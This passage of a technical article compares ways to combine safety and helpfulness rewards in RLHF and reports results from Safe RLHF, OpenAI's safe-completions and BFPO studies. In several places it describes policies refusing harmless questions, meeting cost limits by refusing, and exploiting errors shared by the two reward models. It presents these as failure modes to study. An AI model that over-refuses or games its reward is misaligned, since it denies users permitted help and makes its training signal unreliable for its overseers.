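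In human pairwise comparisons, the third-round model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two. Each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had attacked the model. These gains, and the fall in the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%, therefore reflect the whole procedure, not just the multiplier.

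Pandit and colleagues object that the multiplier guarantees safety only on average. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is very harmful. Because the limit applies to the average, the result also depends on the mix of prompts. If answers to red-teaming prompts average a cost of +3 and answers to ordinary prompts average −5, a batch with equal numbers of each meets the limit, while a batch with 80% red-teaming prompts exceeds it.

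Their alternative is a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\text{maximise } J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0).$$

Pandit and colleagues prove that the violation stays below $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards. This holds for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but the theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, and then the penalty needs to be twice as large. The penalty removes the slow adjustment of the multiplier, but they note that it still limits the average cost, so it doesn't solve the problem of the one harmful answer in ten. They report that human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but they also replaced the cost model, so the preference may not be due to the penalty.

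Shared error is especially problematic under a constraint. If the policy finds answers that both models overrate, the estimated average cost falls, and the multiplier then reduces the weight on safety while the policy is exploiting the error. A separate cost model, or regular human labels on new answers, would give an estimate of $J_C$ without the same error.

A policy can also meet the limit by refusing. Liang and colleagues found that their Safe RLHF version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21.2% of the TruthfulQA questions. Once the policy meets the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and so does the incentive to refuse. But if the cost model rates most safe answers as unsafe, as Pandit and colleagues found on their own test set, the policy may never meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps growing. In that case, the cost model needs to be improved rather than the limit changed.

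### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a product in the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that replaces the choice between complying and refusing with a search for the most helpful answer that OpenAI's content policy allows. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

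$$r = h \times s.$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.3 has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on both, so an equally weighted sum can't separate them. Multiplying the scores gives 0.27 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the balanced answer gets the higher reward. For any two scores with average $m$ and gap $g$, the product is $m^2 - g^2/4$, so at a fixed average the reward falls as the gap grows.

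The correlation enters the reward directly, because the average product over the answers to a prompt is

$$E[hs] = E[h]\,E[s] + \operatorname{Cov}(h,s).$$

Suppose the reward is the product of the two scores, and each score averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average reward is 0.396 if the scores correlate at 0.9 and 0.34 if they correlate at −0.5, so the policy can raise its average reward by making its safer answers more helpful than its less safe ones. If the scores vary little around their averages, the product behaves like a weighted sum in which the weight on each score is proportional to the average of the other. On a prompt where answers average 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, safety gets 80% of the weight. Where they average 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, safety gets about a third.

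Multiplying the scores works only if each has a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to both safety scores in the example gives 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 and 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, which reverses the order. Two negative scores would also multiply to a positive reward. Scores from a model trained only on preference pairs have no fixed zero, so they are unsuitable unless one is set separately. OpenAI's safety score has a fixed scale because it measures compliance with a written policy, where 1 means full compliance.

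OpenAI's helpfulness score addresses the problem of refusals by counting both direct help, which does what the user asked, and indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6. If both are fully safe, the second earns six times the reward. Errors in the safety score can still make the policy overcautious. If a complete answer to a harmless question wrongly gets a safety score of 0.4, it earns a reward of at most 0.4, and the policy learns to redirect the user instead. The method therefore needs tests on harmless requests that sound alarming, as well as on dangerous ones.

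Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. For 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

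| Comparison | Training method | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled versions | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled versions | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. In the controlled pair, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, automatic graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

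These results support the method as a whole but are weak evidence for multiplying the two scores. Safe-completion training also changed the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, and it taught three kinds of response (a direct answer, limited guidance and a refusal with alternatives) where refusal training has two. OpenAI did not test the same training with a weighted sum in place of the product. Part of the gain in the automatic grading also comes from its definition of helpfulness, which gives a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a refusal with relevant alternatives up to 3. The human comparison is better evidence about helpfulness, because the raters applied their own idea of what was helpful.

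Multiplying the two scores amplifies any error they share. If an answer deserves 0.5 on both scores and an error adds 0.2 to each, the sum rises by 40%, while the product nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49. But neither score can exceed 1, so a rare odd phrase can't earn a thousand-point reward, as it could with unbounded scores. Building separate graders for the two criteria would reduce the remaining error.

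### Merging the criteria in the labels

Developers can also combine safety and helpfulness before training a reward model, by asking raters for one overall preference. Each rater then decides how much weight to give each quality, and no later training method can change that weighting.

Ji and colleagues compared this with separate labels on the same kind of data in their PKU-SafeRLHF project. They trained three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama, both with ordinary RLHF on the single labels and with Safe RLHF on the separate ones. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training.

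| Starting model | Single label, helpfulness | Separate labels, helpfulness | Single label, harmlessness | Separate labels, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca-2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca-3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. But the training algorithm changed along with the labels, so some of the gain may come from the constraint. Training two reward models on the separate labels and adding their scores with a fixed weight would show how much. Dai and colleagues, who also changed the algorithm, had found a larger gap in their first round, when a policy trained on single labels became much more helpful but improved far less on harmlessness than the Safe RLHF policy did.

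A developer can instead collect two labels and build one ranking from them by rule. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, put safe and helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones, and put unsafe and helpful answers last. Their method, BFPO, needs no reward model. For each pair it sets a target for how strongly the policy should favour the more helpful answer:

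$$g = \tfrac32 I_{\text{more}} - \tfrac12 I_{\text{less}} - \alpha.$$

Here $I_{\text{more}}$ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it is not, $I_{\text{less}}$ is the same for the less helpful answer, and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful answer is safe. A negative target teaches the policy to favour the less helpful answer. (The main experiments list $\alpha$ as −0.5, which would reward the more helpful of two unsafe answers under this formula, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

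Zhang and colleagues prove that, with $\alpha = 0$, their training has the same solution as reinforcement learning on a product. If $p_s$ is the probability that people judge an answer safe, $p_h$ the probability that they find it more helpful than another answer from the policy, and $E_s$ the average of $p_s$ for that prompt, the product is

$$(p_s + E_s)(p_h + \tfrac12).$$

How closely training matches the formula depends on the correlation between helpfulness and safety judgements. Averaging an answer's target over all its possible opponents leaves a term that multiplies the chance of beating each opponent on helpfulness by that opponent's safety. This term reduces to the product $p_h E_s$ for every answer only if helpfulness and safety are unrelated among the answers to the prompt. When they conflict, training optimizes the policy for a slightly different objective from the one in the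 formula.

The experiments trained Mistral-7B on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data. AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, measured helpfulness.

| Training method | Data | AlpacaEval score | Harmless answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Helpfulness only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO | Safety only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO | Both, simply mixed | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO | Both, simply mixed | 13.15 | 89.8% |
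| BFPO | Both | 13.33 | 95.2% |

Mixing the data made the DPO model less safe than training on helpfulness alone. But IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss like BFPO's, recovered most of the difference on the same mixture without any special ranking. When Zhang and colleagues removed the constant $\alpha$ and stopped balancing the two datasets in each batch, 89% of BFPO's answers were harmless, about the same as IPO's, and its AlpacaEval score of 15.59 was higher than IPO's. On this evidence, the safety-dependent targets mainly improved helpfulness, and the extra safety came from the other adjustments.

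Liang and colleagues later trained BFPO and several competing methods on PKU-SafeRLHF data. The refusal rates and GPT-4o scores in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B. The human win rates come from rankings of answers to at most 100 questions. Reward Soup trains a separate model on each score and averages the models' weights.

| Method | Refusals on TruthfulQA | Harmlessness, scored by GPT-4o | Helpfulness win rate, human raters | Harmlessness win rate, human raters |
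|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 8.60 | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 21.2% | 8.44 | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| BFPO | 6.5% | 5.94 | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 10.1% | 8.04 | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Of the four methods, the two that use reinforcement learning on reward scores were the safest and refused most often. BFPO refused least and was the least safe, which contradicts the strong safety results its developers reported. The studies used different training data, and each team's results favoured its own method.

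This kind of ranking handles bare refusals well in principle, because a safe and useful answer always ranks above them. It fails if a rater wrongly marks the useful answer as unsafe, because the target is then −1, the strongest push towards the refusal. A halo effect in the labels is harder to notice, since the two criteria seem to agree and the combined ranking looks sound. Keeping both original labels, from different raters, lets a developer check for this effect and rebuild the ranking later, neither of which is possible with a single overall preference.

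### What to measure before choosing

Before choosing a rule, a developer should sample several answers per prompt from the policy about to be trained, using ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Calculating the within-prompt covariance and the spread of both scores separately for each group shows how much the choice matters. If the correlation is strongly positive in every group, the rules will rank most answers alike. A weighted sum is then a sensible default, because its ranking doesn't depend on the absolute level of either score.

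If the correlation is negative, the next step is to recalculate it without the refusals that offer no alternatives. If the negative correlation disappears, it came mostly from how the models score refusals, and better scores for refusals that do offer alternatives will help more than tuning the weights. If it remains, developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up. A constraint is the most direct way to state that decision, provided that the cost model's zero reliably separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

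The other rules depend on score levels that developers can check by hand. For a gate, they can measure the threshold's precision and recall on unflagged prompts, where unsafe answers are rare. For a constraint, they can check the average cost for each group of prompts and the share of answers above the limit, since an acceptable overall average can hide a high-cost group or many answers above the limit. For a product, they can write a bare refusal, a refusal with alternatives, a partial answer and a full answer to the same request, and check whether the products rank them in the intended order.

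Detecting shared error requires human ratings, with different people judging safety and helpfulness. The developer can predict each score from the corresponding human ratings and correlate the residuals. If the correlation is clearly positive, gains on both scores will overstate the improvement under any of these rules. A short trial run, judged by people or by models not used in the training, would then show how much they overstate it.
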